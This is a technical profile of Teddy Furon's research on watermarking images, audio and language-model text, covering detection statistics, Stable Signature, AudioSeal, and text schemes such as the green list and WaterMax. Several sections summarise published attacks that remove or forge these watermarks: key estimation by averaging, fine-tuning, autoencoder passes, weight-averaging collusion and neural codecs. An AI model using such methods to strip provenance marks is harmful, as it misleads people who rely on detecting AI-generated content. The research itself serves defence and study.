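# Teddy Furon on watermarking generative AI models and their outputs

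## Teddy Furon's career and how watermark detection works

Teddy Furon is a research director at the Rennes centre of Inria, the French national research institute for digital science. He works on multimedia security, mainly digital watermarking, which hides a signal in an image, a recording or a text so that people do not notice it but a matching detector can find it. He began in the late 1990s, when the main concern was film piracy. Since 2021 he has also worked with FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, on watermarks for the output of generative AI models.

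From 1998 to 2001 Furon was a research engineer in the security lab of Thomson Multimedia in Rennes. He received his doctorate from Télécom ParisTech in 2002, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Université catholique de Louvain in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium, and later spent more than a year in the security labs of Technicolor. His early work was on copy protection for DVDs. A recorder can block the copying of a protected film only if it can detect that the film is protected, so every recorder on the market has to contain a detector, and a pirate can buy a recorder and take it apart. Furon and Duhamel (2001), in *Introduction aux méthodes de tatouage asymétriques*, analysed these threats and argued for asymmetric watermarks, in which the detector does not contain the secret used to embed the watermark.

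In his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), Pierre Fernandez counted the watermarking papers published each year. The number rose in the 1990s, declined slightly in the 2010s and rose again in the 2020s. He attributes the latest rise largely to image generators and large language models. Fernandez started the thesis in 2021 and defended it in January 2025, supervised by Furon together with Hervé Jégou and Matthijs Douze of FAIR. The thesis work led to Stable Signature, which marks generated images, and "Three Bricks", on statistical tests for marked text.

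Furon now leads Artishau, an Inria team whose name stands for artificial intelligence, security, traceability and audit. The French register of research units dates the team to 2024 (RNSR, *ARTISHAU Intelligence artificielle*, 2024). It studies machine learning in the presence of an attacker, which includes more than watermarking. In *What is in the black box?*, Furon (2024) set out four tasks for someone who can query an unknown model but not see inside it: fooling a classifier, proving that the model is a stolen copy, proving that a piece of content came from an AI, and tracing that content to its source. He has also held a chair on the security of AI for defence. IRISA, the Rennes computer science laboratory, reports that France's defence innovation agency co-funds the chair.

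In November 2025 he received the 20,000-euro innovation prize from Inria, the Académie des sciences and the software company Dassault Systèmes. The Académie des sciences' *Lauréats des prix en 2025* (2025) describes the prize as being for researchers who have been especially active in technology transfer and innovation.

Donikian (2025), in *Panorama de la R&D à Inria pour les industries culturelles et créatives*, credits the Artishau team with two start-ups, one in digital watermarking, dating from 2015, nine years before the team, and one founded in 2025 to identify AI-generated content. He names neither company and does not mention Furon holding a post in either. The older one is probably IMATAG, which sells watermarks that let businesses track their pictures and videos online; CEPIC, a picture-industry association, introduces Mathieu Desoubeaux as IMATAG's chief executive and co-founder.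 The description of the newer one fits Label4.ai. Its chief technology officer, Vivien Chappelier, wrote "Three Bricks" with Fernandez and Furon, but IMT Starter's *Tag. Detect. Control*, the company's page at its incubator, does not list Furon on the team. None of these profiles shows whether he holds shares or an advisory role in either firm. World Policy Conference's *Nicolas Bodin Guittard*, a profile of Label4.ai's chief executive, records that the company won both the start-up and the research award at the Forum InCyber in 2026. In June of that year, it also partnered with b<>com, a Rennes research institute that has its own watermark for authentic footage (b<>com, 2026).

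### How a detector reaches a verdict

A watermarking system has an embedder that hides a signal, a detector that looks for it, and a secret key that connects the two. In the classic design, spread spectrum, the key seeds a random number generator, which produces a pattern of plus and minus ones, one for each pixel. The embedder adds a faint copy of this pattern to the image. The detector uses the same key to regenerate the pattern, multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. The positive and negative terms roughly cancel in an ordinary image, but the added pattern makes the sum larger in a marked one. Someone without the key cannot compute this sum because they do not know which pixels to add and which to subtract.

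Most recent systems for images and sound replace this recipe with a pair of neural networks. Fernandez describes the usual arrangement: the embedder takes the original image $x_o$ and a message, computes a distortion $\delta$, and outputs the marked image

$$x_w = x_o + \alpha\,\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. During training, a random step between the two networks crops, compresses or otherwise damages the image. One penalty then grows with the visible difference from the original, and another with the number of message bits that the second network, the extractor, gets wrong. A larger $\alpha$ makes the mark hardier and easier to see. The weights of the extractor take over the role of the key here, which creates an awkward choice for anyone who would like the public to be able to check images: Fernandez notes that watermarks which anyone can read and which still resist attack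 are very scarce.

A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as a number identifying a user or a model copy, while a zero-bit watermark only shows that it is present. A multi-bit watermark can also serve as a zero-bit one if the embedder always hides the same message and the detector counts how many of the extracted bits match it.

That count is never conclusive by itself, since some bits of an unmarked image will agree by chance. Detection is therefore a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the content carries no watermark. The detector computes a score and flags the content if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The detector's false-positive rate is the probability that unmarked content reaches $\tau$. The p-value for a particular piece of content is the probability that unmarked content would score at least as high as that piece did.

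Suppose the message has $k$ bits, and unmarked content makes the extractor output independent fair bits, like $k$ tosses of a coin. There are $\binom{k}{i}$ ways to match exactly $i$ bits out of $2^k$ equally likely outcomes, so

$$\text{false-positive rate}(\tau) = \sum_{i=\tau}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{k}}.$$

With $k = 48$, an unmarked image matches 24 bits on average. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, the probability of a false positive is about 3.1 in 10 million. Lowering the threshold to 40 raises it about fivefold, to 17 in 10 million. Fernandez points out that Facebook receives billions of images a day, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false alarms daily. With a billion unmarked images a day, the 41-match threshold would give about 310 false alarms, and the 40-match threshold about 1,650.

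The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a neural network extracts fair, independent bits from ordinary photographs, but nothing guarantees this. If unmarked images agreed with each bit of the chosen message with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the false-positive rate at 41 matches would be about 1.3 in 10,000, roughly four hundred times higher than the formula gives, and a test on a few hundred images would not reveal the difference.

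### One image, many suspects

The same threshold is much less reliable for identifying who made an image than for checking whether it is marked. Suppose a service gives each of its 100,000 users a random 48-bit message, and someone compares an unmarked image with all of them. If $p$ is the false-positive rate of a single comparison, the probability of at least one false accusation is $1-(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. At a threshold of 41 matches, $p$ is about one in three million, and the probability of a false accusation is about 3%.

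Raising the threshold fixes this, but it also makes the detector miss more marked images. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that compression and cropping flip each bit of a marked image independently with probability 10%.

| Matches required (of 48) | False-positive rate, one message | At least one false accusation, 100,000 messages | Marked images still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
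| 40 | 1.7 in a million | 15% | 95% |
| 41 | 3.1 in 10 million | 3% | 90% |
| 43 | 6.8 in a billion | 0.07% | 65% |
| 46 | 4.2 in a trillion | 0.00004% | 13% |

The service would have to raise the threshold from 41 matches to 46 to search 100,000 users with about the same risk of a false match as when it checks for one message. It would then miss most of the marked images. Longer messages ease this trade-off but are harder to hide.

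Users can also work together. The film industry faced this problem long before AI companies did, in what is called traitor tracing, where every customer gets a slightly different copy so that a leak can be traced to its source. Furon (2009), in *Le traçage de traîtres en multimédia*, gave precedents as old as the deliberate roundings in early twentieth-century logarithm tables, and cited the 2004 leak of Oscar review copies, for which the source was fined 600,000 dollars. Intrinsec's *Keynote SSTIC 2009*, notes on the same talk, describes how customers can respond with collusion, mixing several of their copies. This changes the hidden identifier, which may even become that of an innocent customer.

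The standard answer is a code that the mathematician Gábor Tardos published in 2003, and Furon spent several years improving its use. For each position in the message, the designer draws a secret probability $p$, usually close to 0 or 1. Each user then gets a 1 at that position with probability $p$. Colluders who compare their copies can see only the places where the copies differ, and they can choose which version to keep only in those places. If a leaked copy has a 1 at some position, the investigator adds $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ to the score of every user who has a 1 there and subtracts $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ from the score of every user who has a 0. These terms average to exactly zero for an innocent user, whatever the colluders did, but not for the colluders, because the leaked bits came from their copies. Sharing a rare 1 adds more to a user's score, almost 10 points at $p = 0.01$ compared with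 1 point at $p = 0.5$.

The drawback is that the code's length grows with the square of the number of colluders. Tardos's original proof requires about 7,600 bits, far more than 48, to withstand two colluders while keeping the chance of accusing any given innocent user at one in a hundred million.

### Probabilities too small to count

Proofs of this kind are conservative, so the real error rates may be far lower. Researchers could measure them by running the detector on unmarked content and counting the mistakes, but this is impractical when errors are very rare. To see a hundred false positives at a rate of 3.1 in 10 million, they would need about 320 million unmarked images.

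Furon and a group of statisticians worked on a way around this problem. MaRDI portal's *Teddy Furon*, a record in a mathematics database, dates their paper *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation* to 2012. Such methods reach the rare event in stages. For example, a program scores 1,000 random unmarked signals and keeps the 500 with the highest scores. About half of all unmarked signals exceed the lowest score among these survivors, which becomes the first level. The program copies the survivors to bring the group back to 1,000, alters each copy slightly at random, and undoes any alteration that lowers the copy's score below the level. It then repeats the process. Each round raises the level and halves the probability of exceeding it, so 22 rounds bring that probability down to about 2.4 in 10 million. This requires scoring tens of thousands of signals, or some multiple of that if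 each copy needs many small alterations before it stops resembling its parent.

However, the experimenter needs a random model of unmarked content that can be altered step by step, and the estimate is only as good as that model. Tardos-style messages fit well because the designer draws them at random. In 2009 Furon and coauthors used rare-event simulation to estimate how long a Tardos code has to be, and found lengths far below those required by the proofs.

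The technique can be used without watermarks. Furon and Karim Tit applied related statistics to the reliability of neural networks, meaning the very small probability that random noise on an input changes a network's decision. Their 2024 paper, listed on ML Anthology's *Furon, Teddy* page, uses adversarial attacks to steer the sampling towards failures.

### Robustness and security

A watermark is robust if it survives ordinary processing, such as compression or cropping, and secure if it resists an adversary who wants to learn the key, remove the mark or forge it. For years researchers mostly measured robustness. In *Watermarking Security*, Furon, Cayre and Fontaine complained that nearly every advance, from spread spectrum to methods for realigning a distorted image, had improved robustness, while security "received little attention in the watermarking community".

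Spread spectrum watermarking can have a security weakness that robustness tests don't reveal. For example, a pattern might change each pixel by one brightness level in images whose pixels vary by about 50 levels around a known average. In a single image, this variation hides the pattern. But if an attacker averages 10,000 images with the same pattern, the variation shrinks a hundredfold, to half a level, while the pattern stays the same size. The attacker can then guess the pattern's sign correctly at about 98% of the pixels, without damaging any image or using the detector.

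François Cayre, Caroline Fontaine and Furon built a general theory on this observation in *Watermarking security: theory and practice*. Each marked image leaks some information about the key, and they measure how much with tools from information theory. They define the security level as the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key. If the embedder flips the sign of the pattern to encode message bits, averaging fails, so the paper's experiments use blind source separation, a family of algorithms that separate mixed signals.

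Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006) argued in *Watermarking is not cryptography* that many analogies between the two fields, such as treating a watermark's key like a cipher's key, are misleading or wrong. One difference is that encryption stops protecting a film once someone watches it, because a camera can record the screen, while a watermark remains in the recording. Another is that engineers can design encryption and transmission as separate layers in ordinary communications, but can't always separate the layers in watermarking.

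Unlike a cipher key, a watermark key can work when it is only approximately right. A cipher key with one wrong bit yields gibberish, but an attacker whose copy of a watermark pattern is right at 98% of the pixels can erase the mark or stamp it on another picture. In later work, Furon therefore measures an effective key length, $\ell = -\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability that a key the attacker has derived from observed content gives the detector's true answer nearly every time. A seed of 128 random bits can have an effective length close to zero once enough marked images are in circulation.

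Furon also put the matter to a public test with BOWS-2, the second "Break Our Watermarking System" contest, which he and Patrick Bas ran from July 2007 to April 2008. Contestants had to make an online detector miss a zero-bit image watermark called Broken Arrows while distorting the image as little as possible. In the first phase they had little more than the marked images. In the second they could query the detector far more often, which let them find the edge of its detection region by trial and error. In the third they received 10,000 images marked with the same key. Contestants succeeded in every phase. The last phase bears most directly on the theory, because Bas and Andreas Westfeld showed in 2009 that those 10,000 images were enough to estimate the secret key, and then removed the watermark with very little distortion. This period seems to have led to Furon's present view, set out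 in a later position paper, that robustness is not the main problem of watermarking.

Neural watermarks have given forgers a new method, which *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) distinguishes from obtaining the secret key. Without the key, a forger can alter an unmarked picture until the extractor's network represents it in the same way as a picture that carries a known message. The paper uses the word "security" only for the problem of protecting the key, and calls a system secure for a given number of marked images if, on average, a forger who has seen them does no better than chance. The new method relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, calculated changes that mislead a neural network, so keeping the key secret does not prevent it.

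Furon has also worked on that side. Exaly's bibliography *Teddy Furon* (2024) includes a 2021 paper on computing such changes quickly and with little distortion, and a 2022 paper on producing them as real image files, whose pixels take only whole-number values.

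## Watermarks in generated images and speech

Furon's early work with FAIR dealt with ordinary photographs, not generated images. In *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) hid watermarks using a neural network not trained for watermarking. The network had learned from unlabelled images to give nearly the same output after an image was cropped, blurred or recoloured, and a robust watermark must likewise survive such changes.

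The network turns an image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the secret key is a random direction in the space of these vectors. The embedder adjusts the image's pixels in 100 small steps, each tilting the vector slightly towards the key's axis. At each step it also picks a random edit, such as a rotation, a crop or a blur, so that the tilt survives later editing. The detector measures the angle between the vector and the axis. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a slight tilt is strong evidence of a watermark. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector reports a watermark when the angle is below about 84 degrees.

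The rate held in a test on ImageNet, a standard image collection, where the detector flagged one of 1.28 million unmarked images. At the same setting, it found the watermark in 97% of marked images after a 25-degree rotation, in 81% after strong JPEG compression, and in 39% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture. With a network trained on labelled images instead, the figures were 54%, 20% and 6%. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) applies the same idea to copy detection, changing an image imperceptibly so that a search index is more likely to find its edited copies.

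### Stable Signature

Marking each picture separately takes time, and users who run the generator on their own computers can skip this step. The original release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, used post-hoc watermarking, which adds the mark after generating the image. Users could turn this off by disabling one line of source code. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, instead used in-model watermarking, which trains the model's weights so that it produces watermarked images.

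Stable Signature works on latent diffusion models. These generators start from random noise in a compressed representation, remove the noise step by step, and pass the result to a decoder that turns it into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, which is a small part of the model.

The developer first trains an embedder and an extractor together, as described above for neural watermarks, applying crops and JPEG compression to the images between the two. This takes about a day on eight GPUs. The developer then discards the embedder and corrects the extractor's output, because its raw bits don't behave like fair coin tosses. One of them was 1 in 95% of unmarked images. After the correction, the most biased bit was still 1 in 68% of cases. But when Fernandez and his coauthors ran the extractor on 1.4 million unmarked photographs, the false-positive rate closely matched the binomial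 formula, and below one in a million it was slightly lower than predicted.

Next, the developer chooses a fixed 48-bit message $m$ and fine-tunes the decoder. A training image goes through the model's encoder, which compresses it, and then through the decoder, which rebuilds it. The extractor reads a message from the rebuilt image. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i,$$

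where $\mathcal{L}_m$ grows as the extracted bits depart from $m$, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ grows with the visible difference from what the original decoder would have produced. A larger $\lambda$ gives better images and a weaker watermark. The extractor stays fixed throughout, so the decoder inherits whatever robustness the extractor already has. Fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 images and takes one minute on one GPU, which makes it cheap to give every customer a copy with a different message.

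At a false-positive rate of one in a billion, the detector found 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of images that were cropped to half their area, brightened and compressed. At a rate of one in a million, it found more than 90% of the images cropped to a tenth.

Image quality hardly changed. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators, stayed at about 20. The marked images differed from the original model's by about 8 brightness levels out of 255 on average (a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, of 30 decibels), mostly in textured areas where people don't notice. Stable Signature's advantage is that the watermark is built into the generator, but the method was no more robust than post-hoc watermarking. After the combined edit, the extractor read 92% of the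 bits correctly, against 98% when the discarded embedder marked finished images.

Fernandez and colleagues also tested whether the message could identify a user. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the decoder and added made-up signatures to simulate 100,000 users. With an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, they traced 98% of unedited images to the right copy, and 40% after the combined edit, without ever accusing the wrong user.

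### What attackers could remove

Some of the most damaging results come from the original paper. One attack passes an image through an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses the image and rebuilds it. Unrelated autoencoders weakened the watermark only when they visibly damaged the image, lowering its PSNR below 26 decibels. The unmarked version of the generator's own autoencoder erased the watermark while keeping the PSNR above 29 decibels. The paper calls access to this version a strong assumption, because a developer need not release it. But the model in these experiments used the same autoencoder as open-source generators, so an attacker could have downloaded it.

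An attacker who obtains the extractor can erase the watermark with less distortion, and can also forge another user's signature on a real photograph. Fernandez and colleagues therefore concluded that the extractor has to stay private.

Two customers can also collude by averaging the weights of their models. The averaged model still produces the bits their messages share, but the extractor reads a random bit wherever the messages differ. Two random 48-bit messages agree in about 24 places, and the random bits match each colluder's message in about 12 more, for a total of about 36. The paper's threshold for 1,000 users is 44 matches, which each colluder reaches only about 0.3% of the time, even without other bit errors. Fernandez and his coauthors suggested Tardos codes as a remedy, though these need far longer messages.

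They had been more optimistic about the watermark's resistance to fine-tuning. When they tried to train the watermark out of the decoder, artefacts appeared before the bits became unreadable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, found a better way to remove it by fine-tuning. Their attacker had the published parts of a marked Stable Diffusion model and 4,000 ordinary images, but no access to the extractor. After the attack, the detector missed more than 94% of newly generated images at a false-positive rate of at most one in ten thousand. The extractor read fewer than 66% of the bits correctly, but detection required more than 77%.

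The loss of quality was modest. The FID between the attacked model's images and the marked originals was 18 when the attacker had the model's encoder and 26 otherwise, compared with 61 for JPEG compression strong enough to hide the watermark equally well. The test covered only 100 images from one marked model, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. Withholding the encoder lengthened the attack from 14 minutes on one GPU to about six days.

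This is a problem for a method designed for published weights, because anyone who downloads such a model gets nearly everything this attacker needed. Stable Signature still prevents casual removal, and many users may never try anything harder. Keeping the model on a company's servers stops outsiders from fine-tuning it, but it also stops them from switching off a post-hoc watermark.

### AudioSeal

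A forger can insert a few cloned words into a genuine recording, and a detector that gives one result for the whole file may miss them. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presented AudioSeal, a post-hoc watermarking method that gives a separate result for each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio.

AudioSeal trains two networks together. The generator takes a recording and computes a faint sound, the watermark, to add to it. The detector estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each sample. Training replaces random stretches of marked speech with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, and penalises the detector for every sample it labels wrongly, so the detector learns where a watermark starts and stops. Another penalty limits the watermark's loudness relative to the speech at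 the same moment and in the same frequency band, since a louder sound there masks a quieter one. The generator can also add a 16-bit message that identifies a model version.

The main comparison was with WavMark, an earlier system that hides 32 bits in each second of audio. WavMark's detector has to search for the start of a message, so it moves a one-second window along the recording in steps of a twentieth of a second and tries to decode each position. AudioSeal needs only a single pass and was 485 times faster on unmarked audio, which makes up most of what a social media platform would have to check. When one second of a ten-second clip was watermarked, the overlap between the passage AudioSeal flagged and the watermarked one was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for WavMark.

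The table shows the share of marked clips each system detected after an edit, then the share of unmarked clips it wrongly flagged.

| Edit | AudioSeal: detected / false positives | WavMark: detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| 25% faster | 99% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| White noise | 86% / 4% | 54% / 54% |
| Low-pass filter | 99% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| High-pass filter | 82% / 60% | 100% / 0% |
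| Average of all 15 conditions | 98% / 4% | 85% / 14% |

AudioSeal is clearly better overall, but a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, nearly defeats it. The figures are also better than either system would achieve in practice, because San Roman and colleagues chose the most accurate threshold separately for each edit, which an operator who doesn't know how a recording was edited can't do. A detector with an average false-positive rate of 4% would also be useless on a large platform.

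Developers often test their watermarks against only a limited set of attacks, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of 22 audio watermarking schemes. For AudioSeal, the important gap was neural codecs, networks that compress sound into a short code and synthesise it again. AudioSeal did well on EnCodec, the codec its own networks are modelled on. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that detection of AudioSeal's watermark was perfect after MP3 and AAC compression, but fell to between 91% and 55% after the neural codec DAC, depending on the quality setting, and to zero after another, TiCodec. AudioSeal produced no false positives in these tests.

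*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) likewise found that the watermark survived DAC but failed completely after four other codecs (SpeechTokenizer, Mimi, SNAC and NanoCodec). *NeuMark* (2026) also reports that the watermark withstands ordinary processing but degrades severely under neural codecs. All three papers promote rival methods, so their results call for some caution, but they agree that neural codecs can severely weaken the watermark. These codecs have legitimate uses, so a watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

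Deliberate removal is easiest for someone who has the detector. In AudioSeal's tests, such an attacker raised the detection error by around 80% while the speech still sounded good. Attackers without the detector had to degrade the sound severely, so San Roman and colleagues recommended keeping its weights confidential. That protection now looks weaker because *HarmonicAttack* (2025) reports that an attack trained on original and marked audio removed AudioSeal's watermark from every clip in one music dataset without using the detector.

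### Marking parts of an image

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, extended AudioSeal's localized detection to images. Their extractor gives every pixel a detection score and a 32-bit message. The method tests a whole image for a watermark by counting the pixels whose score passes a threshold. It finds multiple messages by grouping marked pixels whose bits nearly agree, which doesn't require the number of messages in advance.

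This helps with collages and partly edited photographs, where earlier watermarks fade as the marked area shrinks. In a test where only 10% of each picture carried a watermark, Watermark Anything detected essentially all of the pictures, while the 2021 self-supervised method detected 0.4%. Watermark Anything could also read five different messages from five patches, each covering a tenth of the image, and got more than 95% of the bits right after a horizontal flip and a change of contrast. It failed when JPEG compression was added to those two edits.

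The false-positive rate in the main test was 0.04%, which is far too high for a large platform. This rate was measured empirically and, unlike Stable Signature's, has no formula, so an operator can't calculate the threshold needed for a rate of one in a billion. Sander and colleagues concede that 32 bits is a small message and that the watermark is sometimes visible. An operator also has to decide how much of an image must be marked before it counts as AI-generated. Sander and colleagues set the cut-off at 7% of the pixels, but an artist who used AI to repair one corner of a photograph might object to any low cut-off.

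### Marking the training data

In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024), which Furon did not co-author, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues watermarked a music model's training data to avoid relying on the decoder. As *LambdaMark* (2026) summarises the procedure, they added a signal like AudioSeal's to the recordings, converted them into EnCodec's codes, and trained MusicGen, a music generator, on those codes. The model learns to produce codes that carry the watermark, so swapping the decoder does not remove it.

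San Roman and colleagues report that the detector still recognised the model's output after fine-tuning, with more than 75% accuracy at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. According to the conference version, *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2025), fine-tuning lowered detection substantially only when it also made the music nearly as bad as that of a model trained without the protected data. The watermark survived fine-tuning better than Stable Signature's did, although the false-positive rate was ten times that in Hu's test. However, marking the training data suits one watermark per model better than one per customer, because every new message would require training the generator again. The Stable Signature paper had rejected the approach for images for this reason.

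It is hard to tell how far Meta uses any of these methods in its products. In his thesis acknowledgements, Fernandez thanks two colleagues for starting "a production effort for watermarking", but he doesn't name a method or product there. Meta has published code for Stable Signature, AudioSeal and Watermark Anything, as well as the trained weights for Watermark Anything. Because those weights are public, a company that wants a secret extractor would have to train its own.

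### Steering the generator

Furon's more recent image method comes from Inria and Label4.ai, with no Meta coauthor. Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, leave the generator's weights alone and intervene while it is producing an image. At a given denoising step, the program works out what the finished image $x$ would look like and runs an existing watermark extractor $\phi$ on it. It then computes

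$$L = 1 - \cos(\phi(x), u),$$

where $u$ is a secret vector or encodes the message to be hidden. The gradient of this loss shows how to change the unfinished image so that the extractor's output moves towards $u$. The program nudges the denoising in that direction and repeats the process at later steps. It can also compute the gradient for compressed or cropped versions of the image, which adds robustness to edits that the extractor handles badly, without retraining it.

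Guidance raised detection from about 49% to 99% when used with Stable Signature's extractor on Stable Diffusion 2, at a false-positive rate of one in ten billion and averaged over unedited images and five edits. Gesny and colleagues attribute the gain to guidance spreading the watermark over coarse and fine features, whereas Stable Signature's decoder adds it in fine detail, which JPEG compression discards. Guidance shifts colours and shapes slightly but does not worsen the FID.

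The watermark also survives being run through the original autoencoder, which easily removes Stable Signature's watermark. The gradient passes back through that autoencoder's unmarked decoder, so the watermark is built to survive it. In a test with a different extractor, the watermark resisted an attack that averages the differences between marked and unmarked images, because the signal changes from image to image.

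The same paper also covers the statistics of Tree-Ring, a competing method that puts a pattern into the noise from which generation starts. Tree-Ring's original code computed p-values incorrectly. With corrected values, a Tree-Ring detector set to catch 90% of marked images after a crop to half size would wrongly flag about 40% of unmarked ones, compared with about 4 in a trillion for guidance with Stable Signature's extractor.

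Guidance is slow. It needed 130 diffusion steps instead of the usual 25 to match a good post-hoc watermark, and the strongest version needed 325. A user who has the weights can also generate images with the guidance switched off, the kind of bypass Stable Signature was meant to prevent. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* returns to in-model watermarking. It trains a watermarking network on the generator's compressed representations, then teaches either the generator or its decoder to reproduce the watermark without that network.

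## Watermarks in the text and weights of language models

A faint signal is harder to hide in text than in a picture because readers see every word, so most text watermarks act while a language model is writing. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program normally draws one at random according to these probabilities. The watermark replaces the random numbers used in this draw with numbers computed from a secret key.

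The program combines the key with the last few tokens, called the context, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator's output determines which tokens the program favours next. A detector with the same key repeats the calculation at every position in a finished text and scores how often the favoured tokens occur. It doesn't need the model or the prompt, and it can work on an excerpt because the context is in the text.

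Two schemes from 2023 dominate the research. In the method of John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the random numbers select part of the vocabulary, often a quarter, as a "green list". The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by $e^{\delta}$. With $\delta = 2$, a 25% chance that the next token is green becomes a 71% chance. But if the model gave a token outside the list a 99% probability, the chance of a green token rises only from 1% to 7%. The detector counts green tokens, so the watermark is harder to detect in predictable text such as code or a famous quotation.

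The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed changing the draw and leaving the probabilities alone. The key gives each token $v$ a random number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest value of

$$r_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "river" has probability 0.6 and "stream" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The two values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the program writes "stream". Averaged over all possible keys, each token still comes up with exactly the probability $p_v$. The detector adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ for the tokens in the text, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

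### False positives and repeated phrases

In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, including Furon, tested whether these detectors have the false-positive rates that the theory predicts. Earlier studies had checked only about 500 unmarked texts. They used 100,000 Wikipedia passages in several languages, each 256 tokens long, and ten different keys, which gave a million results for each method and context length.

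Detectors usually used a z-test, which assumes that the total score follows a bell curve. The measured false-positive rates were much higher than this test predicted, and the gap closed only with contexts much longer than eight tokens. The bell-curve assumption causes part of the error. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, unmarked passages of 256 tokens contain 64 green tokens on average, and the z-test sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of one in a million at 97 green tokens. The exact probability of reaching 97 is about 3.5 in a million, even if every token is an independent draw. Fernandez and colleagues replaced the z-test with exact formulas, using a binomial distribution for the green list and a gamma distribution for Aaronson's score.

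The measured rates were still too high, because tokens in real text are not independent draws. Suppose an unmarked text has 100 tokens, of which 80 follow different contexts and the other 20 are the same token after the same context, as can happen in a bulleted list. About 20 of the 80 will be green, and there is a one in four chance that the repeated token is green all 20 times. If it is, the total is about 40. The exact formula gives this a probability of 7 in 10,000, although the excess comes from a single draw. If the repeated token is counted only once, the total is about 21 out of 81, which is ordinary. In the Wikipedia data, a repetitive entry about a genus of insects had a p-value of $10^{-21}$.

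The remedy is to score each combination of context and token only once. The measured false-positive rates then matched the theoretical ones, except when the context length was zero, where false positives were still slightly too common. The paper plots these rates without listing them. A million results provide a solid check at a theoretical rate of one in 10,000, where they should contain about 100 false positives, but only weak evidence at one in a million, where they should contain about one.

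Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, later warned that removing repeats may not be enough, because some phrases are more common than others in natural language and a particular key may happen to favour the common ones. They tried 50 keys, kept the one with the most accurate p-values on unmarked text, and checked the rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. An operator should probably do the same, since a formula that is right on average over keys can be wrong for the key in use.

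Context length also affects robustness. Changing one token alters the context of the tokens after it, so each edit weakens the watermark more when the context is longer. *Three Bricks* tested this on answers from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. With the green list at $\delta = 3$, the detector found 77% of answers with a one-token context and 76% with a four-token context. After about 30% of the tokens were randomly replaced, it found 30% and 3%, respectively. Very short contexts, however, push the model into repeating itself.

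### Answer quality and user identification

Researchers had mostly judged the quality of watermarked text by how far it departed from the model's usual output. Fernandez and colleagues instead tested Meta's LLaMA language models on six standard benchmarks for question answering, mathematics and programming. The smallest model averaged 20.5% without a watermark, 20.4% with Aaronson's method and 19.1% with the green list, using a four-token context. For the largest of the three models, the figures were 32.6%, 32.6% and 32.1%.

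These results are less reassuring for the green list than they look. The tests used $\delta = 1$, a strength at which the detector had found only 2% of the chatbot's answers. Even at that strength, the smallest model's score on one programming test fell from 12.8% to 9.2%. Aaronson's method avoids this problem, but its detection rate depends heavily on how varied the model's output is.

Fernandez and his coauthors also turned both methods into multi-bit watermarks that identify a user. The simplest way is to give every user a separate key, run the detector with each key and choose the user with the lowest p-value. To save computation, they instead generated one list of random numbers at each position and shifted it by a different number of places for each user, so the detector can score all the users together.

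They simulated 1,000 users with 100 texts each, averaging 149 tokens, and added users with no texts to reach 10,000. At an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, the green list identified the right user for 55% of texts and Aaronson's method for 46%. With ten users, the figures were 69% and 61%. Every flagged text was traced to the right user. The texts were unedited, and editing them would lower the identification rates.

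### WaterMax

Both schemes struggle when the model has few plausible ways to continue. *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) instead leaves the model's probabilities and its random draws alone. Among a million unmarked texts, about one will have a p-value below one in a million by chance. If the model answered the same prompt enough times, it would therefore eventually write an answer that passes as watermarked, and the program could keep that one.

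Doing this with whole answers would take more than three million drafts for a 96% chance of success at that threshold, so WaterMax works in chunks. The model writes several drafts of the next few tokens, the program keeps the draft with the lowest p-value, and the model continues from there. With nine chunks and 15 drafts of each, the chance of success is again 96%, and the process takes about as much computation as writing 15 full answers.

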